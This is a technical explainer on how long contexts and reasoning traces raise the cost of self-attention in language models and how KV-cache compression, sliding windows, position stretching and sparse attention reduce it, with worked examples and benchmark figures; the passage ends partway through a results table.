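# How long contexts and inference-time compute are changing self-attention, and what this means for AI scaling

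## How self-attention works and what long inputs cost

Self-attention is how a large language model combines information from different parts of a text. It is the core of the transformer, the neural-network design behind large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. As the model processes each piece of a text, it compares that piece with every earlier one and takes most information from those that match best. These comparisons need little computation for a few pages, but for a large codebase, or the hundreds of steps an AI agent takes on a long task, they can need more than the rest of the model combined. Several laboratories have therefore begun to change how attention works.

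### The operation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *L* layers. The number *d* is the model's width. The basic 2017 transformer had a width of 512 and stacks of six layers. Kimi K3, a recent model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a width of 7,168 and 93 layers, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*.

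Each layer uses self-attention to move information between tokens, then a feed-forward network to transform each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. The model's context is the tokens available to it at that moment, including the ones it has written.

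To carry out self-attention, the model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives three new vectors. The query encodes what kind of information would be useful at that position. The key encodes what kind of information the token holds, and the value is the information itself. Nobody assigns these roles by hand; they emerge in training, because the output for token *t* depends on the vectors in this way:

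$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad \alpha_{t,i}=\frac{\exp\left(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp\left(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

The dot product $q_t\cdot k_i$ measures how well the query of token *t* matches the key of token *i*. The exponential and the division, together called the softmax, turn these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted average of the values. The condition $i\le t$, called the causal mask, excludes later tokens so that the model can't use the next token when predicting it. Dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in the key vector, scales down the scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this scaling, the dot products of vectors with many entries grow so large that the softmax hardly responds to small changes, which slows learning.

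The example below uses three tokens and invented numbers. Each key has four entries, so we divide every score by √4, or 2.

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| cat | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| sat | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, 1) |

"The" has nothing before it, so its weight on itself is 1 and its output is its own value, (1, 0). For "cat", the dot products with the two available keys are 0 and 2. Halving them gives 0 and 1, whose exponentials are 1 and 2.72, so the weights are 0.27 and 0.73. The output is 0.27 × (1, 0) + 0.73 × (0, 1) = (0.27, 0.73). For "sat", the dot products are 2, 4 and 0, which become 1, 2 and 0 after halving. Their exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 1, so the weights are 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, with about two thirds of the total on the verb's subject, "cat". The output is (0.33, 0.76).

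A real layer runs many of these operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, and another matrix combines their results. The basic 2017 model had eight heads in each attention layer, with keys of length 64, and different heads learned to track different relations between words. This is called full attention because each token can attend directly to every earlier token.

Recurrent networks, the main alternative in 2017, process text one token at a time, so information from the start of a text has to pass through every step in between. Self-attention links any two positions in a single step and can process all positions of a training text at once. But its work per layer grows as $n^2 d$, compared with $n d^2$ for a recurrent layer, where *n* is the number of tokens and *d* is the size of the vector representing each token. Vaswani and colleagues noted that attention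 needs less computation when *n* is smaller than *d*, which was usually true of the single sentences that translation systems handled. For very long texts, they suggested letting each token attend only to nearby tokens, but left the idea for later work.

### Prefill and decoding

When a user submits a 10,000-token document, the model first processes the whole input in parallel, a stage called prefill. The first token needs one comparison, the second two, and the third three, so *n* tokens need $n(n+1)/2$ comparisons in every head of every layer. That is about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 tokens and 5 billion for 100,000, a hundredfold increase for ten times the text.

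The model then produces its output one token at a time, which is called decoding. Each new token has one query, which the model compares with the keys of all earlier tokens. The causal mask prevents later tokens from changing the keys and values of earlier ones, so the model can store these in a key-value (KV) cache instead of recomputing them at each step. After a prompt of *S* tokens and an answer of *T* tokens, the cache holds *S* + *T* positions, according to the survey *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026).

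Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, describe two limits on full attention: the number of comparisons in prefill grows with the square of the length, and the cache in decoding grows in proportion to the length. Decoding also has a quadratic term when summed over a whole answer. Each new token is compared with all the tokens before it, so generating $T$ tokens from a prompt of $S$ tokens takes about $ST + T^2/2$ comparisons per head. With a 10,000-token prompt and 100,000 tokens of output, decoding takes about 6 billion comparisons per head, while prefill takes about 50 million.

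The two stages also strain the hardware differently. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them, and either step can be the slower one. In prefill, the chip uses each weight it fetches for thousands of tokens, so calculating usually takes longer. In decoding, it fetches the weights and the whole cache to produce a single token, so fetching takes longer. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, regard slow fetching as a growing problem because memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. From 2012 to 2022, the speed of Nvidia's chips at 64-bit calculations rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

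Serving many users at once makes fetching the weights more efficient, since one fetch can serve all of them. Attention doesn't benefit, because every conversation has its own cache, which the model has to reread for each new token. Memory bandwidth therefore limits this part of decoding at any number of users, as the review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. At long lengths the cache can be about as large as the weights, or larger. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of the online guide How To Scale Your Model by engineers who worked at Google DeepMind, compares attention in prefill and decoding. In prefill, attention involves enough arithmetic to keep Google's TPU chips busy from about 240 tokens on. In decoding, it performs roughly one operation per byte fetched if every head stores its own keys and values, and a longer text does not raise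 that figure.

### When attention becomes the larger cost

The quadratic growth of attention matters little in a short text, where nearly all the arithmetic goes into multiplying vectors by weights. In a standard layer, four *d* × *d* matrices, with $4d^2$ weights in total, produce the queries, keys and values and combine the heads' results. The feed-forward network expands each vector from *d* to 4*d* numbers and back, which takes another $8d^2$ weights. A model of *L* layers therefore has about $12Ld^2$ weights, excluding its vocabulary tables. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so multiplying by the weights takes about $24Ld^2$ operations per token.

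The comparisons come on top of that. At position *n*, a layer computes *n* dot products between the query and the keys, which takes 2*nd* operations across all heads, and then adds up *n* weighted values, which takes another 2*nd*. Over all layers this makes 4*Lnd*. The ratio of the two costs is

$$\frac{4Lnd}{24Ld^2}=\frac{n}{6d}$$

so attention overtakes the weights at *n* = 6*d*. For a width of 8,192, that is about 49,000 tokens.

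Published versions of this calculation differ slightly, mostly in what they count. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) gives the same ratio, but for a whole text, because it counts the pairs that the causal mask discards. Without those pairs, the average token has only half the text before it, and the crossover for the whole text is at 12*d*, or about 98,000 tokens. *How To Scale Your Model* includes the masked pairs but assumes a feed-forward network with a third matrix, as many current models have, and gets 8*d*, or about 64,000 tokens. It concludes that for large models the quadratic cost is not a huge obstacle to training on longer texts.

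That conclusion holds only for models that use all their weights for every token, and many of the largest models no longer do. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Kimi K3 has 896 experts per layer and selects 16, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights are active for any one token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights per token, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Developers can therefore make a model much larger with only a modest increase in computation per token.

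The saving falls almost entirely on the weights. Under full attention each token still has to be compared with all earlier ones, so a smaller weight cost brings the crossover forward. In general it lies at

$$n^*=\frac{N_{\text{active}}}{2La}$$

where $N_{\text{active}}$ is the number of weights in use per token and *a* is the combined width of the heads. (For the standard model above, $12Ld^2/2Ld$ gives 6*d* again.)

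*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test model from MiniMax with 41 layers and 64 heads of width 128, which uses about 6 billion of its 109 billion weights for each token. With full attention, it would reach the crossover at about 8,900 tokens. If every token used all 109 billion weights and the attention stayed the same, the crossover would be near 162,000 tokens. The table gives the compute used by attention as a multiple of the compute used by the weights.

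| Position in the text | Standard model, width 8,192 | MiniMax's test model with full attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 112 |

These are counts of operations, and time on a real chip can differ, especially in decoding, where memory traffic matters more than arithmetic. FlashAttention, a method from 2022, processes the keys and values in chunks and never stores the full grid of comparisons, so working memory no longer grows with the square of the length, though the number of operations still does. At a million tokens, a length that both DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 accept, full attention would remain a substantial part of the computation under any plausible adjustment.

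### Reasoning, compute and scaling

Long contexts can come from documents and codebases, but models now also generate them. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and each of its tokens joins the context that later tokens attend to. It is one way to use inference-time compute, the computation that goes into producing an answer. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

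According to an OpenAI account cited in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), the company increased both the compute for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and the compute for reasoning at inference tenfold for its o3 model, and still saw clear gains. In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek's engineers argue that full attention fundamentally constrains the gains from longer reasoning because its compute grows with the square of the context length. They present their more efficient attention partly as a way to remove that constraint.

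Forecasts of AI progress have relied mostly on training compute, using scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or compute. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters (weights) and found that error fell smoothly and predictably as each of the three grew. Their compute estimate left out the part of attention that depends on text length, which was reasonable because most of their texts were 1,024 tokens long. In a model of width 1,600, about the largest they trained, the omitted term adds about 5% to the compute needed to process a text of that length. In a model of width 8,192 with a million tokens of context, it is ten times as large as the entire estimate.

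Compute per token used to be almost fixed for a given model, but it now depends heavily on the length of the model's input and reasoning. Are developers replacing attention or reducing the compute it needs, and does either change what they get from a given amount of compute?

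## Keeping every token but storing it in less memory

FlashAttention and splitting a text across chips make attention more efficient without changing its output, apart from rounding, because they perform the same calculation in a different order or in different places. Other methods shrink the KV cache by changing what the model stores, which can also change its answers.

### The same calculation with less memory traffic

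A straightforward attention program multiplies every query by every key and writes the scores to the chip's main memory. It reads the scores back to apply the softmax, writes out the resulting weights, then reads the weights back to average the values. For 100,000 tokens, each head produces 10 billion scores, which take up 20 GB at two bytes each. Moving this data takes longer than the arithmetic. The main memory of Nvidia's A100 chip delivers up to 2 TB per second. The small memory beside its arithmetic units is about ten times faster, but holds only 192 KB per processor.

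Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, avoided writing out the grid at all. Their program loads a block of keys and values into the fast memory, uses it for a block of queries and moves on to the next. The obstacle is the softmax, which divides each weight by a sum over all tokens, including those the chip has not loaded yet. The program therefore keeps running totals for each query. In a slightly simplified form, these are the largest score so far, *m*, the sum of the exponentials, ℓ, and the weighted sum of the values, *a*. When a block with scores $s_i$ and values $v_i$ arrives, the program updates them:

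$$m'=\max(m,\max_i s_i),\qquad \ell'=e^{m-m'}\ell+\sum_i e^{s_i-m'},\qquad a'=e^{m-m'}a+\sum_i e^{s_i-m'}v_i$$

After the last block, the output is *a*/ℓ. Subtracting the maximum keeps the exponentials from growing too large, and it cancels in the division.

The token "sat" from the earlier example had scores of 1, 2 and 0. If the first block contains only "the", then *m* = 1, ℓ = 1 and *a* = (1, 0). The second block raises the maximum to 2, so the program multiplies the old totals by $e^{-1}$, or 0.368, and adds the new terms. This gives ℓ = 0.368 + 1 + 0.135 = 1.503 and *a* = (0.503, 1.135). Dividing *a* by ℓ gives (0.33, 0.76), the same output as before.

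Training needs the attention weights again when it works out how to adjust the model. FlashAttention recomputes them block by block instead of storing them. In a test on GPT-2 medium with 1,024 tokens, Dao and colleagues found that this raised operations from 67 to 75 billion, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

Developers still use FlashAttention and rewrite it for new generations of chips. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) reached 71% of the maximum arithmetic speed of Nvidia's B200. That chip multiplies matrices about twice as fast as its predecessor but computes exponentials no faster, so the softmax had become a bottleneck. FlashAttention-4 approximates some of the exponentials with polynomials on other arithmetic units, and the error is smaller than the rounding error of 16-bit numbers.

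Since the blocks can arrive in any order, they can also be stored on different chips. *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context* (Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel, 2023) gives each chip one stretch of the text and arranges the chips in a ring. Each chip compares its own queries with the keys it holds, while passing those keys and their values to its neighbour and receiving the next block. If the blocks are long enough, the transfer finishes before the arithmetic does, so it adds no time. On 32 A100s, a model with 7 billion weights could train on texts of about 4 million tokens, compared with 128,000 for the best earlier method.

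Another option is to give each chip different heads, but a model may have too few. Qwen3-235B, for example, has only four key-value heads, according to *Unleashing Scalable Context Parallelism for Foundation Models Pre-Training via FCP* (2026). Splitting along the text, which divides the work among chips without reducing the total, is still used for very large models. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, used it to train a reasoning model with a trillion weights.

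Serving programs can also waste less memory. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) reports that reserving space for each conversation in advance leaves 60 to 80% of the cache memory unused. Programs such as vLLM instead allocate small blocks as the text grows, which cuts the waste to below 4%. If many requests begin with the same instructions, the program can store the keys and values for those instructions once.

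### How many bytes each token takes

FlashAttention does not shrink the KV cache, whose size depends on how many numbers each layer stores per token. Let *H* be the number of query heads, *G* the number of key-value heads, $d_h$ the width of each head and *b* the bytes per number. The examples below use a model with 95 layers, 64 query heads of width 128 and two bytes per number.

| Method | Bytes per token and layer | Example | Cache for a million tokens |
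|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head attention | $2Hd_hb$ | 32,768 | 3,113 GB |
| Grouped-query attention, 8 key-value heads | $2Gd_hb$ | 4,096 | 389 GB |
| Multi-query attention, 1 key-value head | $2d_hb$ | 512 | 49 GB |
| Multi-head latent attention | $(d_c+d_r)b$ | 1,152 | 109 GB |

In multi-head attention, the original design, every head stores its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention divides the heads into groups, and the heads in each group share one set of keys and values. Each head still has its own query, but the heads can specialise less because those in the same group compare their queries with the same keys and average the same values. Multi-query attention is the extreme case, with one set of keys and values for all heads.

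With eight key-value heads, a layer stores 2 × 8 × 128 numbers per token, which take 4,096 bytes. Over 95 layers, that is 389,120 bytes per token, or about 390 GB for a million tokens. The cache alone would fill five of Nvidia's H100 chips, which hold 80 GB each. Each chip reads at most 3.35 TB per second, so reading the whole cache takes at least 23 milliseconds. One user would therefore get at most about 43 tokens per second, even if reading the weights took no time.

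When eight query heads share one key-value head, attention also performs eight operations per byte fetched instead of one. Singh calculates that an H100 needs about 295 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, so fetching remains the slower step.

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stores one compressed vector per token and layer. The model computes this vector, $c_i$, with a learned matrix, and a further matrix $U_h$ for each head *h* would turn it back into that head's key. The model doesn't need to rebuild the keys, however, because

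$$q\cdot(U_hc_i)=(U_h^{\top}q)\cdot c_i$$

It can transform the query once and compare it directly with the stored vectors. A similar step works for the values.

Position complicates this. Most models mark a token's position by rotating its key, and the angle differs for every stored token, so the model can't move the rotation to the query along with $U_h$. DeepSeek solves this by separately storing a short rotated key that all heads share. DeepSeek-V3 uses 512 numbers for the compressed vector ($d_c$) and 64 for the rotated key ($d_r$). It therefore stores 1,152 bytes per token and layer, while ordinary multi-head attention with the same 128 heads would store 65,536, according to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026).

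*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) puts DeepSeek-V3's cache at 70 KB per token across all layers. Llama-3.1 405B, which uses grouped-query attention, needs 516 KB. To achieve this saving, a token's keys and values in each layer have to be recoverable from 512 numbers, and each comparison of a query with a key uses 576 numbers instead of 128. The extra arithmetic adds little time to decoding, because the chip is mostly waiting for memory. The saving also depends on the software. *KV-LTM* (2026) calculates that a program storing the rebuilt keys and values of DeepSeek-V2-Lite needs about 8.9 times as much memory as one storing the compressed vectors.

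Current models use both methods. Tan and colleagues list K2-Horizon as using grouped-query attention in every layer and Kimi K3 as using latent attention in a quarter of its layers. Developers can also convert a finished model from grouped-query to latent attention. *MLAfication* (2026) reports that converted models produced between 1.03 and 1.85 times as many tokens per second in its tests.

A smaller cache helps mostly by letting more requests fit in memory. In some layers of Google's Gemma 4 31B, the keys and values come from the same projection, so storing both in full is partly redundant. Bainsla (2026), in *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once*, removed the overlap and stored 37.5% fewer numbers in those layers. With three requests of 32,000 tokens, memory traffic fell by less than 4%, because the weights made up about 85% of it. But the smaller cache left room for a fourth request, which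 raised total output by 24%. At 64,000 tokens, the reduction wasn't enough to fit another request, and output fell slightly.

None of these designs reduces the number of comparisons, so the quadratic cost of prefill and training remains.

### Windows, sinks and fewer digits

In a layer with a sliding window, each token attends only to the most recent *w* tokens. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the cache stops growing after *w* tokens. Gemma 4 31B uses a window of 1,024 tokens in 50 of its 60 layers. By Bainsla's figures, these 50 layers need 0.84 GB of cache for a 32,000-token text. If they kept every token, they would need about 27 GB.

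A window layer can't directly access text from before its window. Information from that text can still pass from window to window through successive layers, but each step mixes it with other information. Zhao and colleagues consider windows harmful to reasoning over long contexts. Current models therefore keep some layers that attend to every earlier token. Gemma 4 31B has 10 of these layers, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 10 alongside 60 window layers. In long contexts, these few layers account for most of the cache and nearly all the comparisons.

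Adding a window to a model that was trained without one causes a further problem. Softmax weights have to sum to one, even when no earlier token is relevant to the query. Trained models often put the spare weight on the first few tokens, which researchers call attention sinks. When the window moves past those tokens, the weight shifts to others and the output deteriorates. StreamingLLM, an early remedy, permanently keeps the first few tokens along with the window. The model can then write coherently for millions of tokens, but it can't retrieve anything from the discarded middle. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs without Retraining* (Batista, Vatai and Wahib, 2026) notes that keeping the sinks recovers only part of the lost accuracy. Its own method still keeps the first 256 tokens, but adds a search for relevant older text. Some newer designs weaken the sinks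 themselves. Arcee AI's Trinity Large does this by scaling attention's output with a learned gate, according to *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026).

Quantisation keeps every token in the cache but stores each number with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the cache of the 95-layer example to about 195 GB, and 4 bits would halve it again, apart from a small overhead for scaling factors. Rounding the numbers loses information, and the loss is worst for keys because a few of their entries are much larger than the rest. For example, if one entry is 30 and the others lie between −1 and 1, the 16 levels that 4 bits allow, spread evenly from −30 to 30, are 4 apart, so every small entry is rounded to either −2 or 2.

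KIVI stores 2 bits per number. It gives each entry of the key vector its own scale across many tokens and keeps the most recent tokens at full precision. Singh finds that simple methods lose quality quickly below 4 bits, while methods like KIVI can go lower. Eight bits seem fairly safe. Bainsla expected an 8-bit cache to change more of Gemma 4's answers than his own rearrangement did, but his test showed no clear difference between the two. Most of his questions were short, so this is weak evidence about long texts. Low precision can also be combined with latent attention. In *MLAfication*, using both gave up to 2.86 times the original output.

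### Stretching the position encoding

A model also needs to handle positions beyond those it saw in training. The attention formula takes no account of word order except through the causal mask, so most models add rotary position encoding (RoPE). It divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point on a plane. At position *t*, it rotates pair *j* by the angle

$$t\,\theta_j,\qquad \theta_j=10{,}000^{-2j/d_h}$$

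where *j* runs from 0 to $d_h/2-1$. (Many models use a larger base than 10,000.) If a query at position *t* meets a key at position *i*, only the difference between their angles affects the dot product, so the score depends on the distance *t* − *i*.

The first pair turns by 57 degrees per token and distinguishes nearby tokens. With a head width of 128, the last pair needs about 54,000 tokens for a full turn. In training on texts of 4,096 tokens, this pair therefore never turns by more than 27 degrees. At 32,768 tokens it reaches 217 degrees, and the model's scores can become unreliable.

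Position interpolation, a method from 2023, divides all positions by the stretching factor. With a factor of 8, token 32,768 gets the angles of token 4,096, so every angle stays within the range used in training. But the first pair turns by only 7 degrees per token, which makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. The model usually needs some further training to adjust.

YaRN, also from 2023, stretches the pairs by different amounts. It fully interpolates the slow-rotating pairs, partly interpolates those in between, and leaves the fast-rotating ones unchanged because they already made many full turns in training. It also multiplies the scores by a factor slightly above one, which sharpens the softmax when the weight is spread over more tokens.

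Qwen3 235B handles 32,000 tokens natively and 131,000 with YaRN, according to Raschka. Some newer models rely less on rotary position encoding in the layers that attend to the whole text. In those layers, Gemma 4 31B rotates only a quarter of each key, and Trinity Large uses no position encoding.

Stretching changes the angles, but every token still has a key and a value, and each query is still compared with all the earlier keys. Going from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens increases the cache in the 95-layer example from about 12 GB to about 50 GB and multiplies the number of comparisons in prefill by 16.

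## Reading only some tokens: sparse attention

A sliding window reduces the number of comparisons by dropping old text, whether or not it is relevant. Sparse attention also limits how many tokens each query reads, but it selects them by content, so they can be anywhere in the text.

### Selecting first, attending second

In a sparse layer, a small component called the indexer first scores the earlier tokens, or blocks of neighbouring tokens, and keeps those with the highest scores. Attention then runs with the same formula as before, except that both sums cover only the selected tokens. Tan and colleagues note that most sparse methods keep the softmax in this way.

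In the three-token example, full attention gave "sat" weights of 0.24 on "the", 0.67 on "cat" and 0.09 on itself, and an output of (0.33, 0.76). If the indexer keeps only "the" and "cat", their weights rise to 0.27 and 0.73, and the output is (0.27, 0.73), which is close to the full-attention output. If it drops "cat" instead, the output is (1.00, 0.27). The accuracy of sparse attention therefore depends on whether the indexer keeps the tokens that would have received most of the weight.

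The number of tokens needed to cover most of the attention weight varies greatly. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Full Attention Strikes Back* for attention heads that retrieve distant information. For a query that needed one planted fact, two tokens carried 96.6% of the weight, but for the word "Galápagos" in a long passage, covering 90% took about 8,000 tokens.

Many designs select whole blocks of tokens because chips read contiguous memory much faster than scattered entries. *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also reports that neighbouring tokens often receive similar attention weights in a model with full attention, so a block with one useful token may well contain others.

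### Scoring a block by its average

*MoBA* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Mixture of Block Attention, which uses a very simple indexer. The indexer averages the keys in each block and scores the block by the dot product of the query with that average. The query then attends to the highest-scoring blocks and its own block. This needs only one comparison per block, but averaging can hide a single relevant token.

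Xiao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention*, calculated how likely that is. Averaging over a block of *B* tokens divides a relevant key's advantage by *B*, while the random variation between blocks shrinks only with the square root of *B*. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

$$\text{SNR}=\Delta\sqrt{\frac{d_h}{2B}}$$

where Δ is the combined advantage of the relevant keys in the block and $d_h$ is the width of the head. With a width of 64 and Δ = 4, the ratio is 1 for blocks of 512 tokens and 2 for blocks of 128. Under a normal distribution, any given irrelevant block then outscores the right one 16% or 2% of the time. A long text can have thousands of blocks, so this difference matters.

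Xiao and colleagues tested the prediction on models with 340 million weights, keeping the number of tokens read constant. In one test, the models had to find a fact planted in an 8,000-token text. Accuracy was 41% with blocks of 512 tokens, 64% with 256 and 92% with 128, compared with 99% for full attention. Smaller blocks didn't help in a harder version of the test, where accuracy was 30%, 14% and 25% for the same block sizes and 69% for full attention. Mixing each key with those just before it, which helps related tokens to cluster, raised the score for blocks of 128 from 25% to 67%.

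With small blocks, the original program ran slower than full attention because it had to store more scores and make more scattered memory reads. Xiao and colleagues wrote a new program, FlashMoBA, which collects all the queries that selected a block and processes them together. It was up to 14.7 times as fast as FlashAttention-2.

### Native Sparse Attention

DeepSeek's Native Sparse Attention, from February 2025, replaces the simple average with a learned summary. Each layer computes three attention outputs and adds them using learned gates:

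- The first attends to summaries. A small network compresses 32 tokens into one key and one value, and a new summary starts every 16 tokens.
- The second attends to 16 blocks of 64 tokens. These are the first block, the two most recent, and those whose summaries received the most attention weight.
- The third attends to a window of the last 512 tokens.

The summaries contribute to the layer's output, so ordinary training improves them. The attention weights on the summaries also serve as scores for the blocks, so no separate indexer is needed. Query heads that share keys and values also share a selection, because otherwise the chip would have to fetch every block that any of them selected.

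At 65,536 tokens, each query reads about 4,100 summaries, 1,024 selected tokens and 512 recent ones. Full attention reads 11.6 times as much. Yuan and colleagues report an 11.6-fold speedup in decoding, but they calculated it from the amount of memory read. In training, they measured attention running 9.0 times as fast in the forward pass and 6.0 times as fast in the backward pass. The number of summaries grows with the text, at about one per 16 tokens, so the reduction in reading can never exceed 16-fold.

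Yuan and colleagues trained two models, one with sparse attention and one with full attention, each with 27 billion weights and on 270 billion tokens. The sparse model did better on seven of nine general benchmarks and scored 0.469 on the long-text benchmark LongBench, compared with 0.437 for the full-attention model. After further training on mathematical reasoning, the sparse model solved 14.6% of problems from the AIME, a US school mathematics contest, compared with 9.2% for the full-attention model. Because each model was trained only once, these results are stronger evidence that sparsity did no obvious harm than that it helped.

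### A separate indexer

DeepSeek changed the design for its V3.2 model, which scores individual tokens. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the score of token *s* for the query at token *t* is

$$I_{t,s}=\sum_j w_{t,j}\,\text{ReLU}\left(q^I_{t,j}\cdot k^I_s\right)$$

The indexer has its own small queries and keys, marked *I*. Each of its heads *j* computes a dot product, ReLU replaces negative results with zero, and the weights $w_{t,j}$ determine how much each head contributes to the score. Each comparison takes little compute because the indexer has few heads and uses 8-bit arithmetic. The layer then attends to the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, or 1.6% of a 131,072-token text. All query heads share this selection.

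MiniMax Sparse Attention, from June 2026, scores individual tokens but selects blocks. Lai and colleagues designed it for grouped-query attention. In their test model, 64 query heads share four key-value heads in groups of 16. The indexer computes one query for each group and one key for each token. A block's score is the highest dot product between the group's query and any key in the block. Irrelevant neighbours can't dilute this maximum as they can MoBA's average, but the indexer has to compare the query with every token's key to find it. Each group attends to 16 blocks of 128 tokens, again 2,048 tokens in total, and always includes the block with the current token.

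Using 16 large blocks suits the hardware. Like FlashMoBA, MiniMax's program loads a block once for all the queries that selected it. With 128 tokens per block, it performs about 85 operations per byte fetched, compared with about 16 for processing one query at a time. Finding the best 16 blocks in a text of 128,000 tokens took 0.8 milliseconds on an H800 chip, while finding the best 32 blocks of 64 tokens took 2.0 milliseconds.

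In small-scale tests, Lai and colleagues saw little sign that larger blocks make the selection too coarse. As block size rose from 32 to 128, prediction error hardly changed. Scores on the retrieval benchmark RULER rose from 72.5 to 73.8 at 8,000 tokens and fell from 66.1 to 64.6 at 32,000.

### Training the indexer

These indexers can't learn from the model's prediction errors. A slightly different score usually leaves the selection unchanged, and with it the prediction, so the error gives no indication of which way to adjust the score. DeepSeek and MiniMax instead train the indexer to imitate the attention weights. Let *P* be those weights, averaged over the heads that share a selection, and *Q* the softmax of the indexer's own scores. The training loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

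$$D(P\parallel Q)=\sum_j P_j\log\frac{P_j}{Q_j}$$

The loss is zero when the indexer's distribution matches *P*. For "sat", *P* is (0.24, 0.67, 0.09). An indexer that rates all three tokens equally has a loss of 0.27. Training reduces this loss mainly by raising the score of "cat".

An untrained indexer would select tokens almost at random, so training starts with a warm-up in which the model uses full attention and the indexer learns from all the attention weights. DeepSeek's warm-up lasted 2.1 billion tokens, with the rest of the model frozen. MiniMax's lasted 40 billion tokens. In a new model, attention starts out spread evenly and sharpens within a few hundred steps, so the attention weights change while the indexer is learning from them. Lai and colleagues found in a 10-billion-parameter model that the warm-up improved results on both short tasks and long-context retrieval.

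After the warm-up, the KL loss covers only the selected tokens. This avoids computing full attention, but the loss doesn't directly correct the indexer for leaving out a relevant token.

Both companies also prevent the KL loss from changing the rest of the model. When Lai and colleagues allowed it to, scores on short-text benchmarks gradually fell. They suspect the loss was pushing the model toward simpler attention, which is easier to imitate. When they gave the KL loss more weight, training broke down within a few hundred steps.

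The trained indexer learned to select the first block, where attention sinks form, though no rule required it. Apart from that block and the nearby text, each of the four groups selected different distant passages. Lai and colleagues also trained a model that always read the first block and a window of recent tokens, with the same total budget. This model predicted text from agent tasks less well than the model with the indexer.

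### How much arithmetic it saves

For a text of *N* tokens, Lai and colleagues put the operations in one layer of full attention and one layer of their sparse attention at

$$F_{\text{full}}=2Hd_hN^2,\qquad F_{\text{sparse}}=Gd_IN^2+4Hd_hNkB$$

Here *H* is the number of query heads, *G* the number of key-value heads, $d_h$ the head width, $d_I$ the width of the index vectors, and *k* the number of selected blocks of *B* tokens. In the sparse version, the first term covers the indexer, which computes dot products for *G* heads but doesn't sum values. The second term covers attention to the *kB* selected tokens.

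The test model has *H* = 64, *G* = 4, $d_h$ = 128 and *kB* = 2,048. Setting $d_I$ to 128 as well reproduces the 28.4-fold saving that Lai and colleagues report for a million tokens. Dividing by *N* gives the average cost per token, shown here in millions of operations per layer:

| Length of text | Full attention | Indexer | Attention to selected tokens | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 537 | 17 | 67 | 6.4× |
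| 131,072 | 2,147 | 67 | 67 | 16× |
| 1,048,576 | 17,180 | 537 | 67 | 28.4× |
| 8,388,608 | 137,439 | 4,295 | 67 | 31.5× |

Attending to the selected tokens takes a fixed amount of compute, but the indexer still scans the whole text. The indexer uses $Gd_I/2Hd_h$ = 512/16,384, or 1/32, of the compute of full attention, so sparse attention can never reduce compute by more than 32-fold. Prefill compute still grows quadratically with the length of the text, but with a much smaller constant.

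With sparse attention, this model's crossover moves from about 8,900 tokens to about 220,000. At position one million, attention uses just under four times as much compute as the weights, instead of 112 times. The indexer accounts for nearly all of the remaining attention compute.

### The comparison at 109 billion weights

Lai and colleagues trained three versions of this model, each on 3 trillion tokens. The first used full attention throughout, and the second used sparse attention for everything except the warm-up. The third used full attention for 2.6 trillion tokens, then switched to sparse attention for the last 400 billion, which included its own warm-up. The table shows some of the results, including the third model's largest losses.

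| Benchmark | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Converted late |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
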